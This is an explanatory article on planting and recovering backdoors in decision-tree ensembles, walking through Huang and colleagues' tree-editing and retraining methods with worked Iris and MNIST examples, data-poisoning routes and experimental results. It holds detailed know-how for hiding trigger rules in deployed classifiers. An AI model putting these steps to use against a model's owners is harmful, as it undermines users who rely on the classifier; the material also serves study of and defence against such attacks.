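# Planting backdoors in tree ensembles and the difficulty of recovering them

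## Decision trees, forests and the rules that can be planted in them

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and boosted trees are the common kinds. Someone with access to the model or its training data can alter the model so that it gives a chosen label to every input that meets a chosen condition, but still classifies ordinary inputs about as well as before. The alteration is a backdoor if it serves an attacker who hides it from the model's owner or users. Researchers study how an attacker can plant such a rule, how a defender can detect it, and how hard it is to recover an undisclosed rule.

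Most work on backdoors concerns neural networks, but tree ensembles remain in wide use. Shen, Dong and Priebe (2025), in *Decision Tree Embedding by Leaf-Means*, describe decision trees and random forests as highly competitive on medium-sized standard datasets, partly because they need little data preparation. They also note that a large ensemble gives up much of the interpretability of a single tree. This makes a planted rule harder to notice, because a person can read all of one small tree and spot an odd branch but can hardly do the same for two hundred large trees.

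Evasion attacks on tree ensembles, in which the attacker changes the input but not the model, came before backdoor attacks. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, computed, for a given input to a trained model, the nearest input that gets a different label. Bachl, Hartl, Fabini and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, put backdoors into models, including random forests, that distinguish attack traffic from normal network traffic, and proposed a way to prune the backdoor from a forest.

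In October 2020, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020) of the University of Liverpool gave a more general treatment in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They presented two methods for planting a rule and one for recovering it, and argued that planting is computationally easy while recovery is computationally hard. The journal *Machine Learning* received the manuscript in November 2020 and published it online on 24 November 2021, a month after they had revised the preprint. They call a rule "knowledge" and planting it "embedding" because they have benign uses in mind as well as attacks. They call recovery "synthesis" in the 2020 version and "extraction" in the published one.

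### Trees, paths and votes

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a constant, and the result determines which branch to follow. The last branch ends at a leaf, which holds a label. A route from the root to a leaf is called a path. Any path can be written as an if-then statement that assigns the leaf's label if every test on the path has the result that leads to that leaf.

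Huang and colleagues illustrate their methods on a tree for the Iris data, a classic set of flower measurements with three species and four features (the length and width of the petals and of the sepals). Their tree has eight paths. With repeated tests on the same feature merged, they are:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| petal length ≤ 2.6 | setosa |
| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.95 and petal width ≤ 1.65 | versicolor |
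| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.95 and 1.65 < petal width ≤ 1.75 | virginica |
| petal length > 4.95 and petal width ≤ 1.55 | virginica |
| petal length > 4.95 and 1.55 < petal width ≤ 1.75 | versicolor |
| petal length > 4.85 and petal width > 1.75 | virginica |
| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.85 and petal width > 1.75 and sepal width ≤ 3.1 | virginica |
| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.85 and petal width > 1.75 and sepal width > 3.1 | versicolor |

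Every possible flower satisfies exactly one of these conditions. A flower with petals 4.5 long and 1.4 wide follows the versicolor path in the second row, whatever its sepal measurements. No path tests sepal length.

Single trees are unstable: a small change in the training data can produce a quite different tree. A random forest counters this by growing many trees, each from its own random sample of the training data, and letting them vote. For a forest $M$ of $n$ trees $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the label of an input $x$ is

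$$M(x) = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(T_i(x), y)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the tree's label is $y$ and 0 if it is not. In words, the label with the most votes wins. With three or more labels a winner may have less than half of the votes. But once more than half of the trees agree on a label, the others cannot change the outcome, so an attacker who controls 101 trees out of 200 controls the forest.

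An input follows one path in each tree, so its route through a forest of $n$ trees is a combination of $n$ paths, called a joint path. The condition of a joint path is that the conditions of all $n$ paths hold, and its label is the one that wins the vote among their leaves. A hundred trees with eight paths each allow $8^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$, but many of these have contradictory conditions that no input can meet. For example, one path might require a petal shorter than 2.6 and another a petal longer than 4.95.

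Boosted trees, which are often trained with XGBoost, hold numbers in their leaves instead of labels. Training adds the trees one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. To classify an input, the model adds up the numbers in the leaves the input reaches and derives the label from the total, so a few trees with large numbers can outweigh many with small ones.

### The form of a rule

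The rules that Huang and colleagues consider all have one form. Take a set $G$ of features, and for each feature $f_i$ in it a lower bound $l_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$. The rule is

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in G} f_i \in [l_i, u_i]\Big) \Rightarrow y$$

which reads: if every feature in $G$ lies in its range, the label is $y$. Features outside $G$ may have any value. The rule they plant in the Iris tree has two features in $G$, each with a range that has shrunk to a point: if the sepal width is 2.5 and the petal width is 0.7, then versicolor.

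Their example of a backdoor uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 grey pixels whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The trigger is a small white patch near the bottom right corner, and the model classifies any digit with this patch as an 8. To write this as a rule, let $G$ be the four pixels of the patch, a two-by-two square with first coordinate 24 or 25 and second coordinate 25 or 26. Each pixel in $G$ has lower bound $1-\epsilon$, for some small number $\epsilon$, and upper bound 1, so it must be almost white. The other 780 pixels can have any value, and the label $y$ is 8.

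Local robustness fits the same form. A classifier is robust at an input $x$ if all inputs close to $x$ get the label of $x$, where "close" means that no feature differs by more than some distance $d$. Written as a rule:

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in F} f_i \in [f_i(x) - d,\; f_i(x) + d]\Big) \Rightarrow M(x)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ in the input $x$. Most owners would be glad to have this robustness rule in their model. It restricts all 784 pixels and so applies only to near copies of one image, whereas the white-patch rule restricts four pixels and applies to images of every digit. Both rules have the same format, and whether a rule is an attack or an improvement depends on who planted it and who knows about it. A defender who finds a rule in a forest therefore still has to work out whether it is a backdoor.

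Huang and colleagues write that the format also covers triggers such as a sticker on a traffic sign or a pair of glasses on a face, but this is true only if the object always lands on the same pixels. Glasses on a face that moves around in the picture would need a separate rule for each position. Conditions that compare two features, such as "the petal is longer than the sepal", do not fit the format either, because no fixed set of ranges expresses them. Results about recovering rules of this form therefore do not show whether more sophisticated triggers can be recovered.

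### Three tests of a planting

Planting a rule $\kappa$ in a forest $M$ produces an altered forest $\kappa(M)$, which Huang and colleagues judge by three criteria.

Preservation means that the altered forest is about as accurate on clean data as the original. With $D_{test}$ for a set of ordinary test inputs and $acc$ for the share that a model classifies correctly, the condition is

$$acc(M, D_{test}) - acc(\kappa(M), D_{test}) \le \alpha_p$$

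The threshold $\alpha_p$ is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and the paper does not fix its value. A clean input that happens to meet the rule's condition will also get the target label, so a planter does best to choose a condition that ordinary inputs rarely meet. The Iris rule is an example, since no flower in that dataset has a petal width of 0.7.

Verifiability concerns triggered inputs. To make one, take an ordinary input $x$ and move each feature that violates the condition to the nearest value inside its range, leaving the rest alone. Call the result $\kappa(x)$, and let $\kappa D_{test}$ be the test set after this change to every input. The demand is

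$$acc(\kappa(M), \kappa D_{test}) = 1.0$$

where the correct label for a triggered input is now the target label. There is no tolerance: all triggered inputs must get it. An unaltered forest comes nowhere near this by accident. In the authors' experiments an original forest of 200 trees for the handwritten digits gave the target label to 9.6% of triggered inputs, about what one would expect with ten digits.

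*CatBack* (2025) plants backdoors in models for tabular data by poisoning the training set. With 1% of the training data poisoned, XGBoost models on two datasets gave the target label to between 93.6% and 99.1% of triggered inputs. Any of those rates would be enough for an attacker who can try again, but all of them fall short of the 100% that the verifiability test requires. That stricter standard makes more sense for honest uses, where someone may want to rely on the rule. Even then, a perfect score on a finite test set is weaker than a proof that the rule holds for every input that meets its condition.

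Stealth is the most loosely defined of the criteria. Huang and colleagues require that $M$ and $\kappa(M)$ be hard to tell apart, but they give no formula for "hard"; in practice they test the planted rule against some detection methods. A defender who kept a copy of the original forest can detect the change by comparing the two files, but a customer who bought the model has only $\kappa(M)$. Huang and colleagues treat recovery as the strong form of detection because it gives the defender the rule itself, not just a suspicion that one exists. They require stealth only when the planting is an attack, while the other two criteria apply to any planted rule.

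### Who can plant a rule

An intrusion detection model takes features of a network connection, such as its duration and the number of packets sent, and labels the connection benign or malicious. An attacker who has planted the rule "if these two features have these values, then benign" can later shape malicious traffic to match the rule and evade detection. Intrusion detection suits a backdoor unusually well because the attacker produces the traffic and so controls many of its features. Random forests are also a standard choice for this task.

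A hired training service has the most freedom. The customer sends a dataset, and the service trains a forest and returns it. The service can add records to the data, change the training procedure or edit the finished trees. The customer sees only the resulting forest, but still has the original data and can test the forest on it.

Someone who can alter a stored model, such as an employee with write access to the server, can plant a backdoor without any influence over training. The model file lists every test and every leaf, so the attacker can edit them directly. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the backdoor, because the data stay clean.

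An attacker who can alter only the training data has less control, because the victim trains the model and the attacker cannot choose the resulting trees. However, this route is open to the most people. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) lists several ways to do it in intrusion detection: upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site such as Kaggle or Zenodo, set up a site that imitates the source of a genuine dataset, or infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data for others. The attacker has to add the trigger to some records and flip their labels. The paper is about neural networks, but these steps do not depend on the type of model. In 2019, Bachl and colleagues found that an attacker able to modify the training data could get attacks past the detector efficiently.

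Huang and colleagues instead distinguish "white-box" and "black-box" settings. In the white-box setting the planter edits the trees directly, which either the training service or the person with write access could do. In the black-box setting the planter cannot access the training algorithm, so they add samples to the data and retrain. The name is a little misleading, because "black-box" usually means that the attacker cannot look inside the model, and here the planter reads the trained trees between rounds to see which paths still need changing. For a random forest, the planter also adds samples after each tree has received its own random share of the data. Somebody who uploads a poisoned file to Kaggle can do neither, so the black-box method is closer to what a dishonest training service could do than to ordinary data poisoning.

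### Easy problems, hard problems and solvers

In the claim that planting is easy and recovery is hard, "easy" and "hard" are terms from complexity theory, which measures how a method's worst-case running time grows with the size of its input. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling the input multiplies a running time of $n^2$ by four and one of $n^3$ by eight, while a running time of $2^n$ doubles with each element added to the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time.

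The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula such as

$$(x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_4) \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_3 \vee \neg x_4)$$

Each variable is either true or false, and each bracket, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes all the clauses true at once. This formula is satisfied when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_3$ is false, whatever the value of $x_4$. There are only 16 choices to try with four variables, but about $10^{15}$ with fifty.

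Checking a proposed answer is quick, even with many variables, because it only requires substituting the values and checking each clause. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which a "no" does. "Is it true that no choice of values satisfies this formula?" is a coNP question, since one satisfying choice shows that the answer is no. "Does every input that meets this condition get label $y$?" is also a coNP question, since one counterexample shows that the answer is no.

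A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If 3-SAT reduces to some problem B, then a fast method for B would also give a fast method for 3-SAT, so B is at least as hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so reducing 3-SAT to a new problem is enough to prove that the new problem is NP-hard. Translating in the other direction, from the new problem into a logical formula, shows only that a program for such formulas can solve the new problem, not that the problem is hard.

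Whether 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 and was still unsettled when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) appeared on 28 November 2026. In August 2026 the best known method took about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ variables, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), an entry in an online list of open problems. Many researchers assumed that the time had to grow exponentially, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October an OpenAI model refuted it with a method that takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ steps, as Aaronson reported in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II* (2026). That is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so 3-SAT still does not count as easy. Anthropic published a separate refutation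 and noted in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

In practice, people give such formulas to a solver. A SAT solver either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or determines that none exist. A typical solver sets one variable, works out which others this forces, and continues until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible, then goes back and tries another, so it does not go through every combination. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as "petal width ≤ 1.65", which suits decision trees because their paths consist of such comparisons. Problems that also involve optimising a quantity call for other kinds of solver.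 Kantchelian and colleagues used a solver for mixed integer linear programs (MILP) to find the smallest change to an input that alters its label.

Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, remark that practical instances of SAT are often solvable very efficiently, but that solvers run in exponential time on some of them. A defender therefore cannot infer from a proof that recovery is NP-complete how long the search will take on a particular forest. The defender has to run the solver to find out, and if it reaches its time limit, the forest may or may not contain a planted rule.

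## Planting a rule by editing the trees

*CatBack* lists directly altering a trained model as one way to plant a backdoor. This is more practical for a tree than for a neural network because every test in a tree has a plain meaning, so the attacker can work out in advance exactly which inputs an edit will affect.

The white-box method of Huang and colleagues adds nodes to a trained tree until a given rule holds. The code is public, in a tool called EKiML, and Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain how to run it in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*. The user writes the rule into a source file, picks a dataset, and chooses either a single tree or a forest and either white-box or black-box planting. The program can also save the altered model.

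### Sorting the paths

The method begins by comparing every path of the tree with the rule. There are three possibilities:

- An unrelated path tests none of the features in the rule's condition.
- A consistent path tests at least one of them, and some input can satisfy both the path and the rule.
- A contradictory path tests at least one of them in a way that no input satisfying the rule can pass.

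A path contradicts the rule if their ranges for any feature don't overlap, even if they agree on every other feature. For example, if the rule requires a petal width of 0.7, a path for petal widths up to 1.55 is consistent with it and a path for petal widths above 1.65 contradicts it. When a test splits the rule's range for a feature, the paths on both sides are consistent with the rule on that feature, because some triggered inputs will go each way.

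A triggered input meets the rule's condition by construction, so it can never follow a contradictory path, but it might follow any other. An unrelated path doesn't test the rule's features, so any input that follows it will still follow it after the attacker adds the trigger. At least one triggered input follows each consistent path, by definition. If any unrelated or consistent path ends in the wrong label, some triggered input will get that label. The rule therefore holds in the tree exactly when all the unrelated and consistent paths end in the target label.

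Huang and colleagues call an unrelated or consistent path "unlearned" if its label differs from the rule's. Planting the rule means getting rid of every unlearned path.

Their Iris rule is "if the sepal width is 2.5 and the petal width is 0.7, then versicolor". The eight paths of the Iris tree compare with it as follows:

| Path | Label | Relation to the rule | Unlearned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| petal length ≤ 2.6 | setosa | unrelated | yes |
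| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.65 | versicolor | consistent | no |
| petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 | virginica | consistent | yes |
| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.95, 1.65 < petal width ≤ 1.75 | virginica | contradictory | no |
| petal length > 4.95, 1.55 < petal width ≤ 1.75 | versicolor | contradictory | no |
| petal length > 4.85, petal width > 1.75 | virginica | contradictory | no |
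| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.85, petal width > 1.75, sepal width ≤ 3.1 | virginica | contradictory | no |
| 2.6 < petal length ≤ 4.85, petal width > 1.75, sepal width > 3.1 | versicolor | contradictory | no |

Only two paths need converting. One is the setosa path, because a flower with a short petal, a sepal width of 2.5 and a petal width of 0.7 satisfies the rule and follows that path. It is the easier one to overlook because it tests none of the rule's features.

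Larger trees have many more unlearned paths. In the experiments, a single tree for the MNIST digits had 3,130 on average. Each path in a tree of depth 20 tests at most 20 of the 784 pixels, so most paths never test the few pixels in a rule. Most of these paths end in a digit other than the target.

### Adding two tests and a leaf

The crudest way to convert an unlearned path is to overwrite the label on its leaf. In the Iris tree, this would ruin the model by making it classify every setosa as versicolor. Huang and colleagues instead insert a small branch that diverts only inputs with a particular feature value.

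Suppose the rule requires feature $f$ to lie within $\epsilon$ of some value $b$, and the attacker wants to insert the detour just above a node $v$. The new nodes work like this:

1. Test whether $f \le b - \epsilon$. If so, go on to $v$ as before.
2. If not, test whether $f \le b + \epsilon$. If so, stop at a new leaf that holds the target label.
3. If not, go on to $v$ as before.

The edit adds two tests and one leaf. Inputs with $f$ in the interval $(b-\epsilon, b+\epsilon]$ get the target label, and all others keep their previous output. The interval excludes its lower end, so an attacker who needs to include it sets the first constant slightly lower. The two constants need not be equally far from $b$, and the interval can have any width.

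If $v$ is a leaf at the end of an unlearned path, the edit splits that path into three. One path is for inputs whose value of $f$ is too low for the rule, and another is for inputs whose value is too high. Both keep the old label, but no triggered input can reach them because they contradict the rule. Triggered inputs follow the third path, which ends in the target label. If $v$ is higher up and several unlearned paths run through it, the same three nodes convert all of them at once.

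### Choosing where to insert the tests

A single insertion at the root would plant the rule in one step. It would also catch every clean input with that value of $f$, including inputs on contradictory paths, where there was nothing to fix. Insertions at the leaves avoid this, but there may be thousands of them, and Huang and colleagues point out that standard pruning easily removes additions at the leaves. Their algorithm looks for a place in between by climbing from the leaf towards the root:

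1. Take an unlearned path and start at its leaf.
2. Check whether all paths through the current node are unlearned. If not, stop climbing.
3. Check whether at least one of the rule's features is absent from the tests at and below this node. If not, stop climbing.
4. Record the node as a candidate, move up to its parent and go back to step 2.
5. When the climb has stopped, pick one of the candidates at random, pick one of the absent features at random, and insert the two tests and the new leaf above that node.
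6. Cross all paths through that node off the list of unlearned paths, and continue with the next path on the list.

The climb always yields at least one candidate. Only one path ends at a given leaf, and a leaf has no tests below it, so the starting point passes both checks. (The published pseudo-code narrows its list of features during a climb and never restores it for the next path. An implementation has to do that, or it can run out of features.)

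The check in step 2 stops the climb below any node that a contradictory path shares. Inserting tests at or above such a node would change how the tree treats clean inputs on that path, and could create paths that no input can follow. For example, if the attacker inserted the petal width tests near the top of the Iris tree, above the node that tests whether petal width is at most 1.75, one path would require a petal width of at most 0.69 and then one above 1.75. Step 3 guards against the same problem when the contradiction would come from unlearned paths. Kantchelian and colleagues had already required this kind of logical consistency between tests in their work on evasion attacks.

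The climb also stops below a node shared with a path that already has the target label. Such a path needs no conversion, and leaving it alone limits the growth of the tree. Once the algorithm has inserted tests above a node, none of the paths through that node remain on the list. Every node above it now has some converted paths running through it and fails the check in step 2, and every node below it has no unlearned paths left. Each path from the root to a leaf therefore receives at most one insertion, which adds at most two tests, so the depth of the tree grows by at most 2 for each planted rule.

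### Converting the Iris tree

In the Iris tree, the algorithm cannot climb. The setosa leaf's parent is the root, which all eight paths pass through. The unlearned virginica leaf's parent tests whether petal width is at most 1.55, and the other branch of that test is a contradictory path. The algorithm therefore makes both insertions directly above the leaves.

The algorithm chooses a feature at random for each. Say it picks petal width for the setosa leaf and sepal width for the virginica leaf, with $\epsilon = 0.01$. The setosa path becomes:

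- petal length ≤ 2.6 and petal width ≤ 0.69: setosa
- petal length ≤ 2.6 and 0.69 < petal width ≤ 0.71: versicolor
- petal length ≤ 2.6 and petal width > 0.71: setosa

The virginica path becomes:

- petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 and sepal width ≤ 2.49: virginica
- petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 and 2.49 < sepal width ≤ 2.51: versicolor
- petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 and sepal width > 2.51: virginica

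The tree now has twelve paths instead of eight, and its depth has increased from 4 to 6. It classifies any flower with sepal width 2.5 and petal width 0.7 as versicolor, whatever its petal length. Such a flower reaches the new leaf on the setosa side if its petal length is at most 2.6, and the new leaf on the virginica side if its petal length is more than 4.95. The original tree already classified it as versicolor for petal lengths in between.

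Because each insertion tests only one of the rule's two features, the edit also changes the prediction for some flowers that match only part of the rule. A flower with petals 5.5 long and 1.5 wide and a sepal width of 2.5 used to be classified as a virginica and is now classified as a versicolor, even though its petal width is far from 0.7. The attacker could prevent this by testing both features before the new leaf, which would add two more tests to the path. For a rule with three features, the full condition would take six new tests instead of two.

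### From one tree to a forest

A forest offers a cheaper way to limit the side effect, because a single tree no longer decides the label. In a forest of $n$ trees, Huang and colleagues edit only

$$q = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$$

of them, which is the smallest possible majority. For 200 trees, $q$ is 101. They also divide the rule among the edited trees. Each gets a partial rule with only some of the original conditions, in the simplest case just one, and the algorithm treats this as the whole rule for that tree.

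A partial rule contradicts fewer paths, so more paths need converting. With only "if the sepal width is 2.5, then versicolor" planted in an Iris tree, the petal width tests no longer rule out any paths, and five of the eight paths are unlearned instead of two. The tree's depth still grows by at most 2, however many features the full rule has.

In a forest of 200 trees, the attacker can plant a rule with three features, A, B and C, by adding the condition on A to 34 trees, the condition on B to another 34 and the condition on C to 33 more, leaving 99 trees unchanged. A triggered input has all three features in range, so it meets the planted condition in each of the 101 edited trees, and they all vote for the target label. Even if the other 99 trees all vote for the same rival label, the target label wins 101 to 99.

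This is why triggered inputs always succeed. The argument makes no assumption about the 99 unedited trees or the rest of the input, so it covers every input that satisfies the rule, including inputs that aren't in any test set.

An input that has only feature A in range gets 34 forced votes for the target label. The trees with conditions on B and C and the unedited trees vote as they did before the edit, so the input's label changes only if the original vote was close enough. The table shows the results for a problem with two labels, assuming the edited trees originally voted in the same proportions as the rest. Each vote count lists the target label first and the correct label second.

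| Features in range | Forced votes | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 10 to 190 | 90 to 110 |
| A only | 34 | 42 to 158 | 109 to 91 |
| A and B | 68 | 75 to 125 | 127 to 73 |
| A, B and C | 101 | 106 to 94 | 146 to 54 |

In the clear case, the label changes only when all three features are in range, as the attacker intends. In the close case, a single feature is enough, so the forest misclassifies a clean input that happens to have that feature in range. With a split like this, one feature changes the label whenever the correct label originally led by fewer than about 41 votes.

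Preservation is therefore not guaranteed, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy lost depends on how many clean inputs have one of the chosen values and how many of those had close votes. Clean inputs that satisfy the entire rule always get the target label. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss is unlikely because a clean input would have to take an unrelated or consistent path in all $q$ edited trees. That condition is too strict. As the close case shows, an input can get the wrong label with only 34 of the 101 edited trees forced, if enough of the others vote for the target label on their own. The paper's conclusion that forests lose less accuracy than single trees is still reasonable, because in a single tree an input with the one tested value changes its label however typical it is otherwise.

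Because a single feature can change the result of a close vote, the attacker does best to choose values that are each rare on their own. Almost every MNIST image has black corners, so a rule that checks for a black corner pixel would affect almost every clean image, while a rule that checks the same pixel for a particular shade of grey would affect hardly any.

The majority argument depends on voting, so it does not carry over directly to boosted trees, which add up numbers. Editing 101 trees out of 200 does not by itself control the sum. Huang and colleagues write that the white-box method applies easily to XGBoost because it works on finished trees, however they were built. The insertion does carry over, but the attacker would have to put large enough numbers in the new leaves to outweigh the other trees, and might then need to edit only a few trees. For forests that predict a number by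 averaging, Huang and colleagues recommend editing every tree. They tested only random forests.

Boosted trees can also be changed after training. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) presents a way to add data to a trained boosted model, or delete data from it, without retraining from scratch. The researchers trained a model on clean data and then added records with a trigger. The model gave the target label to 100% of triggered inputs, much as if the records had been there from the start. When they deleted the records, the rate fell back to that of the clean model. This attack falls between editing a model and poisoning its data, because the attacker supplies the records but the update procedure determines how the trees change.

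### How well it works

Huang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. The two small ones are Iris, with 112 flowers for training, and a breast cancer dataset with 398 cases. The other four, with about 48,000 to 60,000 training records each, are Cod-RNA (RNA sequences with eight features), the MNIST digits, Sensorless (48 features and 11 classes) and a subset of the data from a Microsoft competition on predicting malware.

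They repeated each experiment 20 times with a different random rule. To make a rule, they drew some features at random, gave each a random value between the smallest and largest in the training data, and drew a random target label. The averages for white-box planting in forests were:

| Dataset | Trees | Clean accuracy, before and after | Success on triggered inputs, before and after | Edits per tree | Seconds |
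|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 0.954, 0.954 | 0.364, 1.000 | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 0.952, 0.952 | 0.475, 1.000 | 2.9 | 0.558 |
| Cod-RNA | 100 | 0.961, 0.961 | 0.305, 1.000 | 3.6 | 49 |
| MNIST | 200 | 0.943, 0.943 | 0.096, 1.000 | 3.2 | 1,831 |
| Sensorless | 200 | 0.990, 0.990 | 0.092, 1.000 | 2.7 | 173 |
| Microsoft malware | 300 | 0.710, 0.710 | 0.562, 1.000 | 3.4 | 489 |

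Every forest gave the target label to all triggered inputs, and clean accuracy was unchanged to three decimal places. The majority argument predicts the perfect success rates, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The accuracy figures are more informative because no argument guarantees them.

However, the random rules make preservation easier, because a value drawn at random from the whole range of a continuous feature will rarely match a clean input exactly. The results are weaker evidence of preservation for rules with wide ranges or features with few possible values, where many clean inputs could satisfy part of the condition.

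The MNIST trees in the forest had an average of 2,401 unlearned paths each, and converting them took only 3.2 edits per tree, or about 750 paths per edit. This is surprisingly few edits because the published algorithm never inserts tests above a path that already has the target label, and a branch with 750 leaves in a tree for ten digits would normally include at least a few such paths. The experimental code may have inserted tests higher up than the pseudo-code permits. Triggered inputs would receive the target label either way, but following the pseudo-code as written would probably take many more edits.

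Single trees did almost as well on average. All reached 1.000 on triggered inputs, and clean accuracy changed only for MNIST, from 0.881 to 0.880. But an average over 20 rules can hide a few bad ones, so Huang and colleagues also ran a larger comparison. For each dataset they generated 500 single trees and 500 forests, each with a different planted rule and a new random choice of training data, and plotted the distribution of the accuracy lost. The loss varied much less in the forests. The difference was especially clear on Iris and breast cancer for their other method, which retrains the trees on added samples. Both test sets are small. Iris has 38 test flowers, so one extra error lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

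The method can also plant several rules in the same forest. The researchers tested it with one, three, five, seven and nine random rules on Sensorless and the malware data. White-box planting reached an accuracy of 1.000 on triggered inputs every time. Clean accuracy fell by 0.00002 on Sensorless in each case, which is one additional error per 50,000 inputs, and did not fall on the malware data. Random rules rarely conflict. Two rules conflict if their conditions can hold together but their target labels differ, and no method could plant both in the same forest.

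### Why planting takes polynomial time

The cost of planting a rule follows from the steps of the algorithm. Let a tree have $N$ nodes and depth $d$. It has at most $N$ paths with at most $d$ tests each, so comparing all of them with the rule takes at most about $N \cdot d$ steps. For each unlearned path, the algorithm then climbs through at most $d + 1$ nodes, and at each of them it may have to look through the whole subtree below, which has at most $N$ nodes. That comes to roughly $N^2 \cdot d$ steps for a tree, and for the forest to

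$$q \cdot N^2 \cdot d.$$

Since $d$ is smaller than $N$, the running time grows at most with the cube of the tree size and linearly with the number of edited trees. This bound is loose, because a program that records at each node whether all paths below it are unlearned would need far fewer steps.

The insertions do not enlarge the tree enough to invalidate this estimate. Inputs that miss the rule's range on either side go on to the same node, so a program may have to store two copies of the branch below it. A branch with $k$ leaves then becomes two such branches plus the new leaf, for a total of $2k+1$ leaves. No branch is duplicated twice for the same rule, so the number of leaves at most triples.

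Planting a rule takes little computation because the attacker never has to consider combinations of paths across trees. A forest of 200 trees with 2,400 paths each has about $10^{676}$ such combinations, but the forest satisfies the rule if each of 101 trees satisfies its part, so the attacker can edit one tree at a time. The measured times agree with this. Editing a single MNIST tree took 18.14 seconds, and 101 times that is 1,832 seconds, almost exactly what the forest took. The trees do not depend on each other, so an attacker with more processors could edit them in parallel. Huang and colleagues did not do this, and ran everything on an ordinary PC with 16 GB of memory.

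The estimate is for one rule. When an attacker plants several in succession, each is added to a tree that the previous ones have enlarged. If the program copies branches, the number of leaves could in the worst case triple with each rule, and so grow exponentially. In the experiments, planting nine rules took 16,583 seconds on Sensorless, 96 times as long as one rule, and 45,756 seconds, or almost 13 hours, on the malware data. The depth also grows by up to 2 with each rule, so a tree of depth 20 could reach depth 38 after nine. Huang and colleagues did not aim to plant many rules. They note that a large number of backdoors would be easy to detect and would affect the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

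## Planting a rule through the training data

A planter can also change the training records instead of the trees. The training algorithm then chooses the tests itself, so the planter does not know in advance what the finished trees will look like. Huang and colleagues' second method handles this by trial and error. The planter trains the trees, checks where the rule does not yet hold, adds records there, and trains again.

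### The retraining loop

For a single tree, the method works like this:

1. Train the tree and list its unlearned paths, the ones that would take some triggered input to a wrong label.
2. For each unlearned path, pick at random one training record that follows it.
3. Copy the record, change the copy so that it meets the rule's condition, and give it the target label.
4. Add all the copies to the training data, retrain the tree and list its unlearned paths again.
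5. Stop if there are none left, or if the number of rounds has reached a preset limit. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 2 always finds a record, because training only creates leaves that some record reaches. The altered copy reaches the same leaf as the original, because an unlearned path is compatible with the rule, so moving the rule's features to their nearest permitted values keeps the record on that path. Each wrong leaf therefore receives a record whose label contradicts it, and a tree that grows until it fits its data must add a test to separate that record from the others.

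The Iris tree has two unlearned paths. For the setosa path, the planter might copy a flower with a petal length of 1.4, a petal width of 0.2 and a sepal width of 3.5, change the petal width to 0.7 and the sepal width to 2.5, and label the copy versicolor. The planter does the same with a flower from the virginica path.

The retrained tree that Huang and colleagues show first tests whether the petal width is at most 0.65, whereas the original tree first tested the petal length. The planted rule holds in the new tree, but so does a much broader rule that every flower with a petal width above 0.65 and up to 1.05 is now classified as versicolor, whatever its sepal width. Petal width alone separated the added records from the rest, so a test of sepal width was unnecessary. Tree-building programs usually put a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data, and 0.65 is halfway between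 0.6, the width of the widest setosa petal in the Iris data, and the planted value of 0.7.

Huang and colleagues note that retraining can plant only exact values, such as a petal width of 0.7, while editing can plant a range. A retrained rule may well spread to neighbouring values, as the Iris tree shows, but the planter does not control how far.

### What the planter needs access to

Despite its name, the black-box method requires the planter to read the trained trees after every round. For a forest, the planter also needs access to each tree's separate data.

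A random forest draws each tree's data from the training set with replacement, and makes as many draws as there are records. With $N$ records, the probability that all the draws miss a particular one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 0.37$$

If the planter put the new samples into the common training set, more than a third of them would never reach the tree they were meant for, and others would end up in trees the planter wanted to leave alone. A fresh draw would also change every tree, and therefore the list of unlearned paths, even if the planter had added nothing.

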